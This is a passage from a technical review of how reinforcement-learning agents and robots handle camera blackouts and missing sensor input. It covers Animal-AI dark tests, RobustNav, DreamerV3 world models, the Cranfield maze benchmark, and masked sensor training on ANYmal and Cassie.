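odds of passing = 0.048 × agent factor × level factor

The level factor for the dark tests is 1.06, where 1 stands for basic food retrieval. The difference is not statistically significant. Multiplying the three numbers and converting the odds back into percentages gives these estimates:

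| Agent | Agent factor | Estimated pass rate in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.62 | 3% |
| Random actions | 1 | 5% |
| Hand-written agent with rays | 6.2 | 24% |
| DreamerV3 | 6.5 | 25% |
| ironbar (second in the competition) | 21.9 | 53% |
| Trrrrr | 22.1 | 53% |
| Children aged 6 to 10 | 47.2 | 71% |

These figures are estimates from a model that treats each level as equally hard for every agent, which is only roughly true. For example, the estimate for Trrrrr is 53 per cent, but Trrrrr passed 57.8 per cent. The estimate for the hand-written agent is probably too low, since the dark tests were one of that agent's better levels.

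DreamerV3 did better than chance in the dark, while PPO did no better than chance on most levels. DreamerV3 also did better than PPO in full light, so the gap doesn't show that a learned model of the world helps an agent cope with darkness. The two competition agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, used customised versions of PPO with curricula their makers designed specially. Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps and ironbar for 20 million. PPO's poor result therefore reflects this particular training more than the algorithm.

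### Children in the same arena

The figures for children come from an online study by Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022). Children played 40 of the tasks, four from each level, and the researchers compared 52 of these children with 30 competition agents. They scored each player by the share of the available points collected.

As a group, the children did better than the agents in the dark. A randomly chosen agent had only about a 19 per cent chance of outscoring a randomly chosen child on the four dark tasks. The best agents, however, outscored most of the children on these tasks, with ironbar at the 62nd percentile of the children and Trrrrr at the 74th. Over all 40 tasks, both stood at the 22nd percentile.

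Both agents beat the average child at getting round a small patch of red floor and at collecting three yellow balls. When the patch was large, ironbar succeeded and Trrrrr failed. The reverse happened in a task where the agent had to wait for a better reward. The two agents had similar overall ability but failed in different situations, though four tasks are too few to show a pattern.

The comparison between the children and the agents isn't quite even. The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions, and those who often played games with a joystick tended to do better. The agents received their speed as exact numbers, while the children saw it on a display. That may be one reason the best agents compared so well with the children on tasks in the dark, where players have to keep track of their own movement.

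### Language models in the dark

In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three general-purpose models that accept text and images. None had special training for the arena. Each model received a picture and replied with a short script, such as an instruction to turn 90 degrees or move ten steps. The software ran the script and returned one new picture.

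The instructions warned the models that the lights might go out and advised them to use what they had learned about the arena if this happened. The models could refer back to every earlier picture and script in the episode. The small networks in earlier experiments had neither such a warning nor a complete record.

Even so, the models passed tests mainly on the two easiest levels and occasionally on three others. Mecattaf and colleagues do not list the dark level among these five, and the children did clearly better on it.

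Poor steering may explain this better than poor memory. Mecattaf and colleagues describe models that almost lined up with the food, missed it and then needed several more turns to correct their course. In the dark, a model would have no image to guide those corrections. The method also limited each episode to 30 scripts and showed the models nothing while a script was running, so a brief dark period could pass without a model receiving any black images.

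Each model made only 12 attempts per level, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a language model could do in the arena today.

### Damaged pictures in place of darkness

None of these Animal-AI results compares an agent's score on a dark test with its score on the same test in full light, so an agent may have failed because the lights went out or because it could never do the task. Researchers could easily separate the two by changing only the light settings in the arena's configuration file.

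RobustNav, a 2021 benchmark by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, tests navigation agents in simulated flats, first with intact images and then with images damaged in one of seven ways: poor focus, motion blur, low light, speckle noise, a cracked lens, dirt on the lens or a narrower view. Other tests disturb the robot's movements instead.

RobustNav includes two tasks that depend on sight to different degrees. In point-goal navigation, the agent must reach given coordinates, and a position sensor keeps reporting where the goal is. The agent uses the camera mainly to get round walls and furniture. In object-goal navigation, the agent must find a type of object, such as a television, without being told where it is, so it needs the camera to recognise the target as well as to avoid obstacles.

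The success rate of point-goal agents using only colour images fell by 17 to 65 percentage points under the five kinds of damage described earlier. Dirt on the lens caused the largest drop.

Some agents also had a depth camera, but the visual damage affected only the colour image. These agents therefore kept one reliable source of input, like the racing car that kept its exact speed and position. The test doesn't show what would happen if one fault disabled both cameras.

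Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried two general remedies that don't require rewards in the damaged environment. Data augmentation randomly alters the training images, so the network learns not to depend on their exact appearance. Self-supervised adaptation continues training the network after the damage occurs, using tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as working out which action the agent took between two images.

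Both remedies helped, but agents still performed well below their level with intact images. The practice with rewards described earlier recovered much more of the lost performance, but a robot in a stranger's home has no one to reward it for reaching the right place. In 2021, agents could learn to cope with a known kind of damage, but general protection against unknown damage was still weak.

Neither remedy is likely to help much in a blackout. Altering a picture's colours or position doesn't prepare a network for having no picture, unless the alterations include black frames. The puzzles also become unsolvable, because two black pictures give no clue to the action between them.

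### Agents that never had sight

An agent may score low on degraded images because the task requires sight or because the agent never learned to do without it. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) provide a way to distinguish these explanations in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, where they trained point-goal agents without a camera. The agents sensed only their position and heading relative to the goal, and used a recurrent network as memory.

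These blind agents reached the goal in about 95 per cent of attempts in simulated homes they had never visited. They learned to follow walls and to detect collisions from their lack of movement. Their routes were less direct than those of sighted agents.

Memory was essential to the agents, which drew on about 1,000 steps of past experience, far longer than any gap in the flickering Atari games. Wijmans and colleagues could also reconstruct parts of a home's floor plan from an agent's memory, although they had not trained the agent to make a map. When they passed one agent's memory to a second agent, the second could take shortcuts and skip the first agent's detours.

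An agent of this kind supplies the missing comparison. Let A be the score of an agent trained and tested with sight, B the score of an agent trained and tested without it, and C the score of an agent trained with sight and tested without it. Then

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

The total loss, A − C, has two parts. A − B is how much sight helps with the task, and no training method can recover it while the camera is off. B − C is the loss caused by training only with sight, which better training could in principle remove.

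For point-goal navigation, A − B appears to be small, since sighted and blind agents both succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet the sighted agents in RobustNav succeeded only 33.6 per cent of the time with dirt on the lens, even though they still had a working position sensor and part of the picture. They might have done better by ignoring the camera. The experiments used different simulators and amounts of training, so the gap of about 60 points between these agents and the blind ones is only approximate, but it is hard to attribute to those differences alone.

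Given this result, an agent that navigates well after a blackout may be using its position sensor in a task that barely needs a camera. Success rates also don't capture the full value of sight. An agent that bumps along the walls to the goal counts as successful, just like one that walks straight there, although the collisions and extra time would matter in a real home.

For other tasks, A − B must be large. A blind agent cannot recognise a television, and in the Animal-AI arena it would have to find the food by bumping into it. An agent can do these tasks in the dark only if it saw the target before the lights went out, so when it loses sight matters as much as for how long. A benchmark that reported B for each task would show how much of the loss better training could recover.

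### NavTrust and the position in 2026

Unlike RobustNav, the 2026 benchmark NavTrust, by Jiang and colleagues, damages depth images as well as colour ones. It also addresses two gaps in the earlier work by comparing ways to reduce the harm and including a check on a real robot.

One of its corruptions is a random blackout. If the software decides separately for each frame whether to black it out, most gaps will be short. The test then represents a loose connection better than a dead camera or a covered lens, which would blind the agent until someone fixed the problem.

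Its summary score, the average share of performance kept across eight kinds of image damage, can also hide a weakness to blackouts. An agent that failed completely in a blackout but was unaffected by the other seven kinds would still score 87.5 per cent. An agent that kept 80 per cent under every kind would score lower, although it would be much safer on a robot whose camera might fail. The blackout result is therefore worth checking separately when choosing an agent for such a robot.

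## 2019 to 2025: world models and navigation where the camera fails

An agent whose camera fails might still act sensibly if it could predict what the camera would have shown. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next internal state, and often the next image, from past input and actions. One such agent is DreamerV3, which did better than PPO in the Animal-AI arena. In 2024, researchers at Cranfield University tested DreamerV3 in a maze with zones where the camera went black.

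### Predict, then correct

DreamerV3 keeps an internal state with two parts, a design that *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes for its predecessor, DreamerV2. The memory h is the output of a recurrent network. The code z is a compact summary of the current situation, which the model draws at random from a probability distribution. At each time step the agent makes four calculations:

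hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) (update the memory with the last action)

ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ) (predict the code from memory alone)

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ) (correct the code with the new image xₜ)

aₜ ~ π(a | hₜ, zₜ) (choose an action)

This is a learned version of the ideal agent's belief update described earlier.

During training, the model uses h and z to reconstruct the image, the reward and whether the episode continues. Training also reduces the gap between the predicted distribution p and the corrected distribution q, so the model gradually learns to predict what the image would have added.

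If no image arrives, the agent can leave out the correction and use the predicted code in its place:

ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ), hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, ẑₜ, aₜ), ẑₜ₊₁ ~ p(z | hₜ₊₁), …

The agent can continue like this for as long as the gap lasts, and DreamerV3's policy is already trained to act on codes from p. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), the code comes from q when the model learns from real observations and from p when it generates the imagined experience used to train the policy.

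### A black image in the correction step

DreamerV3 does not skip the correction by itself. In normal operation it encodes every image it receives, as *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) describes. If the camera software supplies a black frame, the agent therefore computes

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, black)

and an encoder that has only ever processed normal views can produce almost any code from it. The damage also lasts longer than in a policy without memory, because the bad code goes into the next memory update. An agent with an excellent world model could lose track of its position within a few black frames, even though its own predictions would have carried it through.

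Training with black frames could fix this. A black frame contains no information about the walls or the goal, so to keep q close to p, the network must leave the prediction unchanged except for recording that the picture is black. It would then learn, in effect, to skip the correction without a flag.

The other remedy is to detect and reject bad images. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* tests this on agents with a single sensor. The agent encodes each image without using its memory, reconstructs it, and rejects it if the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations from the average in normal driving. It then relies on its predictions until an acceptable image arrives, which it uses to realign its internal state. Leaving memory out of the check helps after a long gap, when the agent's prediction may have drifted and a check against it could reject a good image.

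In a four-lane driving task in the CARLA simulator, this agent scored higher than an unmodified DreamerV3 and two other baselines under all five types of damage. The share of frames affected generally mattered more than how badly each frame was damaged. None of the five types blacked out the frame, though glare turned it entirely white.

A frozen image would probably pass the reconstruction check, since an ordinary picture is easy to reconstruct. Comparing images with predictions from memory could catch it. The 2025 work on anomaly detection uses DreamerV3 to predict images 16 steps ahead, then measures their average difference from the images that arrive. A moving robot should see its surroundings change, so a frozen image would produce a growing error. However, the score for a given step is complete only 16 steps later, when a short fault is over and the robot may have hit something.

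In *Beyond Task Success*, Lee and Zhang (2026) tested how stale images affect planning in a simulated robot arm that opens or closes a drawer. The planner uses a world model and a short history of images to compare 300 possible action sequences. They replaced either the latest image or an earlier one with an older image, and both changes shifted the model's internal representation by about the same amount. The plan that ranked first on intact input typically still ranked first when the earlier image was stale, but its median rank fell to 19th when the latest image was stale.

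Late images had no clear effect on success. The arm succeeded in 60 per cent of 50 tasks with intact images and in 66 per cent when all its images were five or ten steps late, a difference that could easily be chance. Replanning may have corrected early mistakes, or several different plans may have worked.

An agent that detects a fault must also decide how far to trust the prediction that replaces the image. *Agentic LinkDreamer* (2026), which concerns vehicles that share sensor data over an unreliable link, treats this as a separate decision and bases it partly on the model's uncertainty.

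### Why errors grow with the length of the gap

During a gap, each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors carry over. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how large the error can become. If a model's prediction is off by at most Δ after one step, then after n steps without correction

error(n) ≤ Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

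K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. It can be calculated for the model or the real environment, and the smaller value applies. Differences shrink if K is below 1, as when two balls roll to the bottom of the same bowl, and can grow if K is above 1. For example, two robots that start a centimetre apart may end up far from each other if only one clips a door frame.

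Suppose that each prediction adds an error of at most 1 centimetre:

| K | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 40 cm |
| 1.1 | 15.9 cm | 4.4 m |

A model that is good enough for a flicker can thus be useless in a long blackout, and a small change in K matters more than a small change in one-step accuracy. Actual errors may be well below the limit, though Asadi and colleagues show that errors can reach it in a deterministic, linear system.

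The theorem assumes a fixed sequence of actions. An agent without camera input chooses its actions from its own predictions, so an error in its estimated position can also make it steer the wrong way. The theorem also compares distributions of possible outcomes, so a perfect model has zero error even when the outcome is unpredictable. If a Doom monster turns left or right at random, the best possible model predicts a 50 per cent chance of each, and after a few seconds the agent still can't determine where the monster is.

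Robustness may also depend on what a model predicts. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares four video encoders on clips with frozen, covered or missing parts, and finds that encoders trained to predict compact features generalise better to missing input than those trained to predict pixels. DreamerV3 falls between these approaches because it predicts compact codes but learns them partly by reconstructing pixels.

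### Withholding images until a model emerges

DreamerV3 learns to predict because its training objective demands it. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, asked whether an agent would learn to predict simply because it could not always see. Their method, observational dropout, lets the agent observe the environment at each step only with probability p, which they call the peek probability. At all other times the policy receives the output of a second network, M:

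oₜ₊₁ = the real observation, with probability p

oₜ₊₁ = M(oₜ, aₜ), with probability 1 − p

If the previous observation was M's own output, M uses it to generate the next one. Each time a real observation arrives, M starts again from that. The policy's input has no label showing whether an observation is real or generated by M.

Freeman and colleagues trained M and the policy together to increase the reward from the real environment. This training does not reward M for accuracy, so M improves only in ways that help the policy act.

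They first used a simulated cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The agent solved the task when it received one observation in ten, and about half the time when it received one in twenty. Gaps averaged 10 and 20 steps at these rates, compared with two in the flickering Atari games. However, this agent received exact positions and speeds rather than images.

To find out what M had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it and then moved them to the real task. With frequent peeks, the agent didn't need a model and didn't develop one. Models that developed under low peek probabilities were more often good enough for a new policy to learn to swing the pole up, though the pole usually stayed up only briefly. The best of these models beat a model of the same size trained explicitly on prediction, but they had no advantage over an explicit model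 ten times as wide.

The models were accurate only where accuracy helped the agent collect rewards. In a simple grid world, a typical model reliably predicted the next view when the agent moved down or right, but not when it moved up or left. The agent could collect its rewards by moving only down and right.

The last experiment used images from a racing game seen from above. A separate network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, and M predicted how those numbers would change. The agent could still drive round the track, with occasional errors, when it missed 70 per cent of the frames. Even a model trained with one real frame in ten predicted small movements of the car and some upcoming bends. After a long gap between real frames, it predicted a bend that wasn't there, and the next real frame corrected the prediction.

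These agents trained and played with the same rate of missing observations, so the results don't show what happens when a camera fails unexpectedly. The software also tracked which observations were missing and replaced each with a prediction, so no black image reached the policy. The racing agent could still drive when it received real observations on 30 per cent of steps, but the gaps between them averaged only about three steps.

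### The Cranfield maze

The benchmark that Wisniewski and colleagues built at Cranfield removes that protection. Its simulated robot has to reach a goal in the 10-metre maze without touching anything. In the camera experiments, the goal is a pink sphere in the centre of the maze, and the robot starts at a random place, facing a random direction. It makes five decisions per simulated second and has 10 seconds, or 50 decisions, to reach the goal.

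In each episode, the software places at random one square zone that blacks out the robot's camera. The zone has sides of 3, 5 or 7 metres, covering 9, 25 or 49 per cent of the floor area, and the robot receives no signal when it enters.

Wisniewski and colleagues compared four algorithms. TD3 is a successor of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, which counters a tendency to overrate actions. The others were PPO, a recurrent PPO with an LSTM between its image layers and its policy, and DreamerV3. They trained each algorithm once without zones and once with 3-metre zones, then ran five batches of 100 test episodes. The table shows average success rates:

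| Algorithm | Trained without zones, tested without | Trained without, tested with 3 m zone | Trained with zones, tested without | Trained with, tested with 3 m zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 90.8% | 73.2% | 86.4% | 80.6% |
| TD3 | 88.8% | 68.4% | 82.4% | 73.2% |
| Recurrent PPO | 82.2% | – | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| PPO | 71.6% | – | 71.0% | 69.2% |

The article gives no figures for the two empty cells but ranks recurrent PPO third and PPO last. DreamerV3 came first in every column. Larger zones caused severe losses for all four algorithms. Training with 3-metre zones reduced those losses, but no agent became reliable.

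Training with zones improved DreamerV3's performance by 7.4 percentage points when a zone was present and reduced it by 4.4 points when none was. On these figures, it improves average performance only if more than about 37 per cent of episodes contain a zone (4.4 / (4.4 + 7.4)). For TD3, which gained less and lost more, the threshold is 57 per cent.

Neither threshold is precise. The standard error of DreamerV3's 73.2 per cent is 6.8 points, so its gain of 7.4 points could be chance. The five batches also seem to repeat only the testing, so a lucky training run could explain some of the differences between algorithms.

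Recurrent PPO was the only algorithm that did not improve in the 3-metre test after training with zones. This surprised Wisniewski and colleagues, who expected memory to help in a partially observable task. But their recurrent agent was hard to train. Only one of the four learning rates they tried worked with the camera, and none worked with a laser scanner. Its failure to improve is therefore weak evidence that memory does not help, especially since the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues depended on memory to cross whole houses.

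### Blind in front of the goal

In the maze, a robot can succeed by never entering the zone. To prevent this, Wisniewski and colleagues tested the same agents on a map with no obstacles and a fixed zone centred on the goal. Every robot that started outside the zone had to drive the last stretch without sight, which was 1.5 to 2.1 metres for a 3-metre zone.

All four agents trained without zones reached the goal almost every time on maps with no zone and almost never on maps with one. The path plots for PPO show 100 successes out of 100 without the zone and 5 with it. Many of the robots entered the dark zone and stopped.

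DreamerV3 also failed here, so a world model alone was not enough to get the agent through the zone. The task hardly required one, since an agent facing the pink sphere at the edge of the zone only had to keep going straight, as the hand-written Animal-AI agent probably did when the lights went out. DreamerV3 most likely failed because it processed the black frames as real images. Wisniewski and colleagues used the default model and list detecting sensor failures and filling the gaps among their ideas for later work. Running the same trained agent with the correction step switched off inside the zone would test this explanation directly, without new training.

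If an agent trained without zones nearly always fails after entering one, then the fall in DreamerV3's maze success rate from 90.8 to 73.2 per cent mostly reflects how often a randomly placed zone lay in its way, which happened in about a fifth of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The 73.2 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how well it navigates in the dark.

After training with 3-metre zones, DreamerV3 reached the covered goal in 87 of 100 episodes, TD3 in 74, PPO in 71 (75 in a separate set of 100 paths) and recurrent PPO in 66. DreamerV3's lead fits the idea that training with black frames teaches a world model to rely on its predictions, but DreamerV3 also navigated best with its camera working.

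PPO improved from 5 successes to 75 simply because training with zones replaced a useless constant action, stopping, with a more useful one. Its paths show that inside the zone it drove in circles until it happened to touch the goal. Its policy has no memory, so every black frame produces the same distribution of actions, and a constant speed combined with a constant turn produces a circle. PPO could not head for the sphere it had just seen because its network did not store the sphere's position.

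Training with more darkness did not help PPO further. Agents trained with dark zones of 5 or 7 metres failed on the open map even when the camera worked throughout, apparently because they had seen too little to learn the basic task.

### What the reward encouraged

In the maze, these agents had learned to circle blindly, which is a good strategy on an empty floor but dangerous among walls. They learned it because the reward penalized standing still as much as crashing. Reaching the goal earned 1, a collision earned −1, and every other step earned −1/50, so an agent that stood still until time ran out also received −1 in total.

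Suppose a robot enters a zone at the start of an episode, and that ten steps of blind driving will end either at the goal, with probability q, or in a crash that costs C. Ignoring discounting, driving beats standing still if

q − (1 − q) × C − 10/50 > −1

which simplifies to

q > (C − 0.8) / (C + 1)

Blind driving is worthwhile if it has at least a 10 per cent chance of success when C = 1, as in the benchmark, but it would need an 84 per cent chance if C were 10.

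The experiments with laser scanners show the same trade in actual crashes. These agents received no image, but always had the exact distance and direction of the goal, and the zones added heavy random noise to the scanner instead of blacking it out. Wisniewski and colleagues plotted 100 episodes for each of two PPO agents:

| PPO agent and test | Reached goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
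| Trained without noise, no zone | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Trained without noise, 7 m zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Trained with 3 m zones, no zone | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Trained with 3 m zones, 7 m zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

Training with noise nearly doubled the successes in the large zone but also more than doubled the crashes. The agent trained with noise is better by success rate and by the reward as defined. The agent trained without noise would be better if a crash were penalized more than about 2.7 times as heavily as running out of time. A warehouse robot that stops and waits for help delays someone by a few minutes, but it may hit a person if it drives on.

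Wisniewski and colleagues call the riskier behaviour unacceptable where safety matters. They say agents trained to maximise reward may choose actions that could be catastrophic. A heavier penalty for crashing may discourage such actions, but too heavy a penalty can make an agent overcautious. Lample and Chaplot's Doom agent, for example, never fired when the penalty for using ammunition was too high. Separating the decision to stop from the task reward may work better. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* suggests that an agent running on prediction alone could switch to a cautious routine, such as pulling over. The world model would then have to stay accurate only for the few seconds a safe stop takes.

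Agents that had not trained in noisy zones stopped or hesitated because the unfamiliar input happened to produce small movements, not because they were designed to be cautious. Another training run might have produced an agent that accelerated.

The benchmark also does not test sensor fusion. Each agent had either the camera or the laser scanner, so none could switch to one when the other failed. The camera and scanner results are not directly comparable, because the scanner agents had access to the goal's location and had to reach a new goal in each episode.

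### Random zones and worst-case attacks

Wisniewski and colleagues call their zones adversarial, although the software placed them at random. They take the term from the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary alters what the agent observes, within set limits, to minimize its return. Training against random zones raises the average return over many placements, whereas training against an adversary raises the return under the worst placement, which in this maze might be a narrow passage or the goal itself. Good results on random zones therefore don't show that an agent can withstand someone who aims a laser at the camera at the worst moment or changes a few pixels to make a wall look like open floor. Protection against attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to ordinary faults either. Wisniewski and colleagues cite work by Korkmaz in which adversarially trained policies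 were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes such as blur and altered brightness.

### A world model that loses its hearing

In *From Pixels to Cooperation*, Akin, Sethi and colleagues (2025) credit a world model's recurrent core with keeping a team of agents on course when sound drops out. Two simulated agents have to meet at a beacon in a maze. One can see the walls but not the beacon. The other gets only a black image and a sound that varies with its distance and direction from the beacon. The agents share a world model with the same predict-and-correct structure as DreamerV3.

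In the robustness test, Akin and colleagues replaced the sound with zeros in half of the time steps. The full system's success rate fell from 91.4 to 85.2 per cent, while a baseline's fell from 82.1 to 30.9 per cent. They attribute the full system's small drop to its recurrent state, which retains the agents' belief about the beacon while the sound is missing. The baseline dropped further, they say, because its fusion method fails when part of its input suddenly becomes zero.

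The baseline has the same recurrent state, however, and differs only in how it combines the agents' inputs. It concatenates their features, while the full system computes a weighted sum whose weights depend on the model's memory. If the recurrent core were enough to bridge the gaps, the baseline should have bridged them too, so the comparison is evidence about the fusion method. A weighted sum may be able to give a silent input less influence, although the article doesn't report the weights during silence. Testing the value of the core would require a version without it.

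It is also unclear whether the agents shared observations during the test. Akin and colleagues say that each agent acts on its own observations after training. In that case, there would be only one set of features to weigh, its weight would always be 1, and the agent that can see would have no direct information about an invisible, inaudible beacon. The reported difference makes more sense if the agents kept sharing observations.

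The experiment removed sound but left the picture intact, so it doesn't show whether the same model would work without camera images. If the software silenced each step independently, the gaps also lasted only two steps on average, as in flickering Pong. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has since used a world model on a physical robot, rather than in simulation, to supply the view from a camera the robot has lost.

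## 2022 to 2026: policies trained to work with any subset of sensors

By 2017, Sensor Dropout and DropPath had shown that a policy can learn to act without some of its sensors, but nearly all the evidence came from simulators. Between 2022 and 2026, robots trained in similar ways hiked a mountain path with a faulty terrain map and walked with several joint sensors switched off. Those physical tests did not involve raw pixels, and the period's main experiments that removed camera images from a reinforcement-learning policy ran in simulation.

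### A walking robot with an unreliable map

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross rough ground. The robot maps terrain heights with a laser scanner or depth cameras. Its policy takes as input the mapped heights around each foot and proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own joints and body movement.

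The map is often wrong, with nothing to flag the errors. Snow leaves it empty, a shiny metal floor appears as a trench, and an overhanging branch appears as a tall obstacle. When the robot's feet slip, it misjudges its own position and the map shifts.

Training took place in simulation, in two stages. First, a teacher policy learned by PPO with perfect information about the terrain, the friction and the forces on the feet. Then a student policy, which had only the readings available on a real robot, learned to copy the teacher's actions. Miki and colleagues damaged the student's height readings in one of three ways, chosen at the start of each episode:

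- ordinary noise, in 60 per cent of episodes
- large errors that differed from foot to foot, as when a map has shifted, in 30 per cent
- noise so strong that the heights carried no information, in 10 per cent.

The student therefore spent some whole episodes effectively blind, far longer than the gaps in the flickering Atari games.

Inside the student, a recurrent network combines proprioception, the height readings and its memory into a provisional estimate b′. From b′ it computes a gate k, a list of numbers that set how much terrain information to let through:

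b = g(b′) + k × l

Here l stands for the features extracted from the height readings, g is a small network, and b is the final estimate on which the policy acts. Training also rewards the student for reconstructing the true terrain from b, which encourages it to close the gate when the height readings are mostly noise.

To test a complete loss of terrain sensing, Miki and colleagues covered the robot's sensors and sent it up and down two steps. It bumped into the first step, revised its estimate of the ground and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. The covered sensors gave the student policy random noise, much like the third training condition, so it had already trained on this kind of fault. The experiment did not test how it would handle a frozen map.

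The robot also handled plausible but false readings. It stepped onto a foam block that looked solid, sank, and lowered its estimate of the terrain height. It walked into a transparent block that its sensors had missed, and raised its estimate. In both cases the robot could correct its sensors using independent evidence from its legs, whereas a robot searching for a television has no such check on its camera.

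Terrain sensing still helped. An earlier controller that relied on proprioception alone began to fail at steps of 20 centimetres, while the new controller reliably climbed steps of 30.5 centimetres. The new controller also walked at 1.2 metres a second on flat ground, twice as fast as the earlier one.

In the field, ANYmal completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain loop in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people. It never fell, and its handlers stopped it only to refit a shoe and change batteries. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held in tunnels and caves, four ANYmal robots covered more than 1,700 metres without falling, in places through dust, fog and smoke. These runs show that the whole system works, but not how much the damaged training maps contributed.

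A robot can use touch to correct a wrong terrain estimate only if it survives the first contact. Miki and colleagues note that when the map has no data beyond an edge, their policy acts as if the ground continues, so the robot may step off a cliff.

*Beyond Egocentric Limits* (2025), a later walking study, gave a four-legged robot a remote depth camera in addition to its onboard one. One policy trained with random losses of the remote camera. It performed as well as a policy trained with only the onboard camera when the remote camera was fully disconnected, and better when the remote view was available. As in the 2017 experiments of Bohez and colleagues, training dropped only the remote sensor, so it did not prepare the robot to lose the onboard one.

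### An encoder for whatever sensors remain

A robot with many sensors can lose them in many combinations, and training a separate policy for each would be costly. Peri, Pandit and colleagues, in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies*, presented in 2024 and published in 2025, trained a single policy for all of them. Their network has a separate encoder f for each sensor, which turns its reading o into a list of 512 numbers. A Transformer then combines the lists:

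h = T(f₁(o₁) + e₁, f₂(o₂) + e₂, …, e₀)

The vectors e₁, e₂ and so on are learned labels that each identify a sensor. The extra entry e₀ is always present and collects information from the others, and the policy acts on h, the output at the position of e₀.

A Transformer computes how much weight each entry should give to every other entry, then mixes the entries using those weights, which always add up to 1. If a camera fails, the software leaves out its entry and the Transformer divides the full weight among the remaining entries, so the network needs no rescaling factor like the one in Sensor Dropout.

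Peri and colleagues handled small sensors, such as joint encoders, differently. They joined all the joint readings into one list, replaced failed readings with zeros, and added a row of ones and zeros to flag which readings were real. When they instead gave each sensor its own entry in the Transformer, training nearly always failed. In their test on a simulated walker, one run out of five succeeded with the largest version of the attention layer, and none with two smaller versions.

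During training, the method picks a random group of between 1 and M − 1 of the M sensors and drops each member of the group with probability p, so at least one sensor always remains. With four image streams, equally likely group sizes and p = 0.5, the policy sees all four streams in about 29 per cent of draws and only one stream in about 4 per cent. Under Sensor Dropout, with every non-empty subset equally likely, these figures would be about 7 and 27 per cent. The newer method can therefore train a policy far more often on intact input, but less often on severe losses.

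### Removing images from a simulated arm

Peri and colleagues tested the method on five simulated manipulation tasks. The robot received colour and depth images from two viewpoints, one on the robot and one beside it. They trained the policies with TD-MPC2, a world-model algorithm that predicts compact internal states, rewards and values without reconstructing images.

They compared their policy with two others. One used the same flexible encoder but trained with all its sensors working. The other was a version of TD-MPC2 that also trained with dropped inputs but had to reconstruct the missing images from its internal state. The table gives average success rates with one of the four streams missing, next to an ordinary TD-MPC2 policy with nothing missing:

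| Task | Ordinary policy, intact | Reconstruction, one missing | Flexible encoder, no dropping in training, one missing | Flexible encoder, dropping in training, one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100% | 72% | 17% | 86% |
| Pick up varied objects | 83% | 62% | 18% | 79% |
| Stack cubes | 96% | 72% | 15% | 82% |
| Open a drawer | 81% | 70% | 19% | 79% |
| Open a door | 76% | 65% | 28% | 77% |

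The fourth column is the most informative. This network could accept any subset of sensors, and the software removed the missing stream instead of replacing it with a black image, but the network still failed most of the time. Designing a network to accept missing input does little good unless it is also trained that way.

Losing one of four streams is a mild fault, however, and an unusual one for real cameras, because colour and depth images from the same viewpoint often come from one device and a loose cable would remove both. A harder test left only one of the four streams, along with proprioception. The policy with masked training kept roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its intact performance on average and succeeded nearly twice as often as the policy that reconstructed images. It did better when the remaining stream came from the camera beside the robot, which could see more of the scene.

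Peri and colleagues take the comparison as evidence against reconstructing missing images. They may be right, but the encoder could explain part of the gap. They also tested a version of their method that kept the masked training but replaced the Transformer with a simpler network similar to the one in Sensor Dropout. The full method's success rate was 93 per cent higher on average over three tasks, which is also nearly a factor of two. Testing a reconstruction policy built on the same Transformer would separate the effect of the encoder from that of reconstruction.

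Other work has kept reconstruction but changed what the network reconstructs. *Learning Fused State Representations for Control from Multi-View Observations* describes an agent that replaces a missing view with a learned marker and trains by reconstructing compact features instead of pixels, so the network doesn't have to model details such as the texture of a table. The agent still performed well when views were missing.

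### Cassie without its joint sensors

The physical test of masked training used Cassie, a two-legged robot that walked without cameras. Peri and colleagues trained its policy in simulation with PPO, dropping readings from four joint sensors in the lower legs (two at the shins and two at the tarsi, the segments below the shins). They then had the real robot walk 2.43 metres at a commanded speed of 0.25 metres a second, which should take 9.72 seconds. Each reported time is the average of two trials.

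| Sensors off | Ordinary policy | Policy with masked training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 s | 10.1 s |
| Left shin | fell | 9.3 s |
| Right shin | fell | 9.2 s |
| Left tarsus | 12.0 s | 7.8 s |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 s | 8.1 s |
| Both shins | fell | 8.7 s |
| All four | fell | 7.7 s |

Staying upright is the important result, because a robot like Cassie topples when its power is cut. With all four sensors off, the robot walked about 27 per cent faster than commanded. The ordinary policy also walked too fast with every sensor working, so the missing sensors may not have caused the error.

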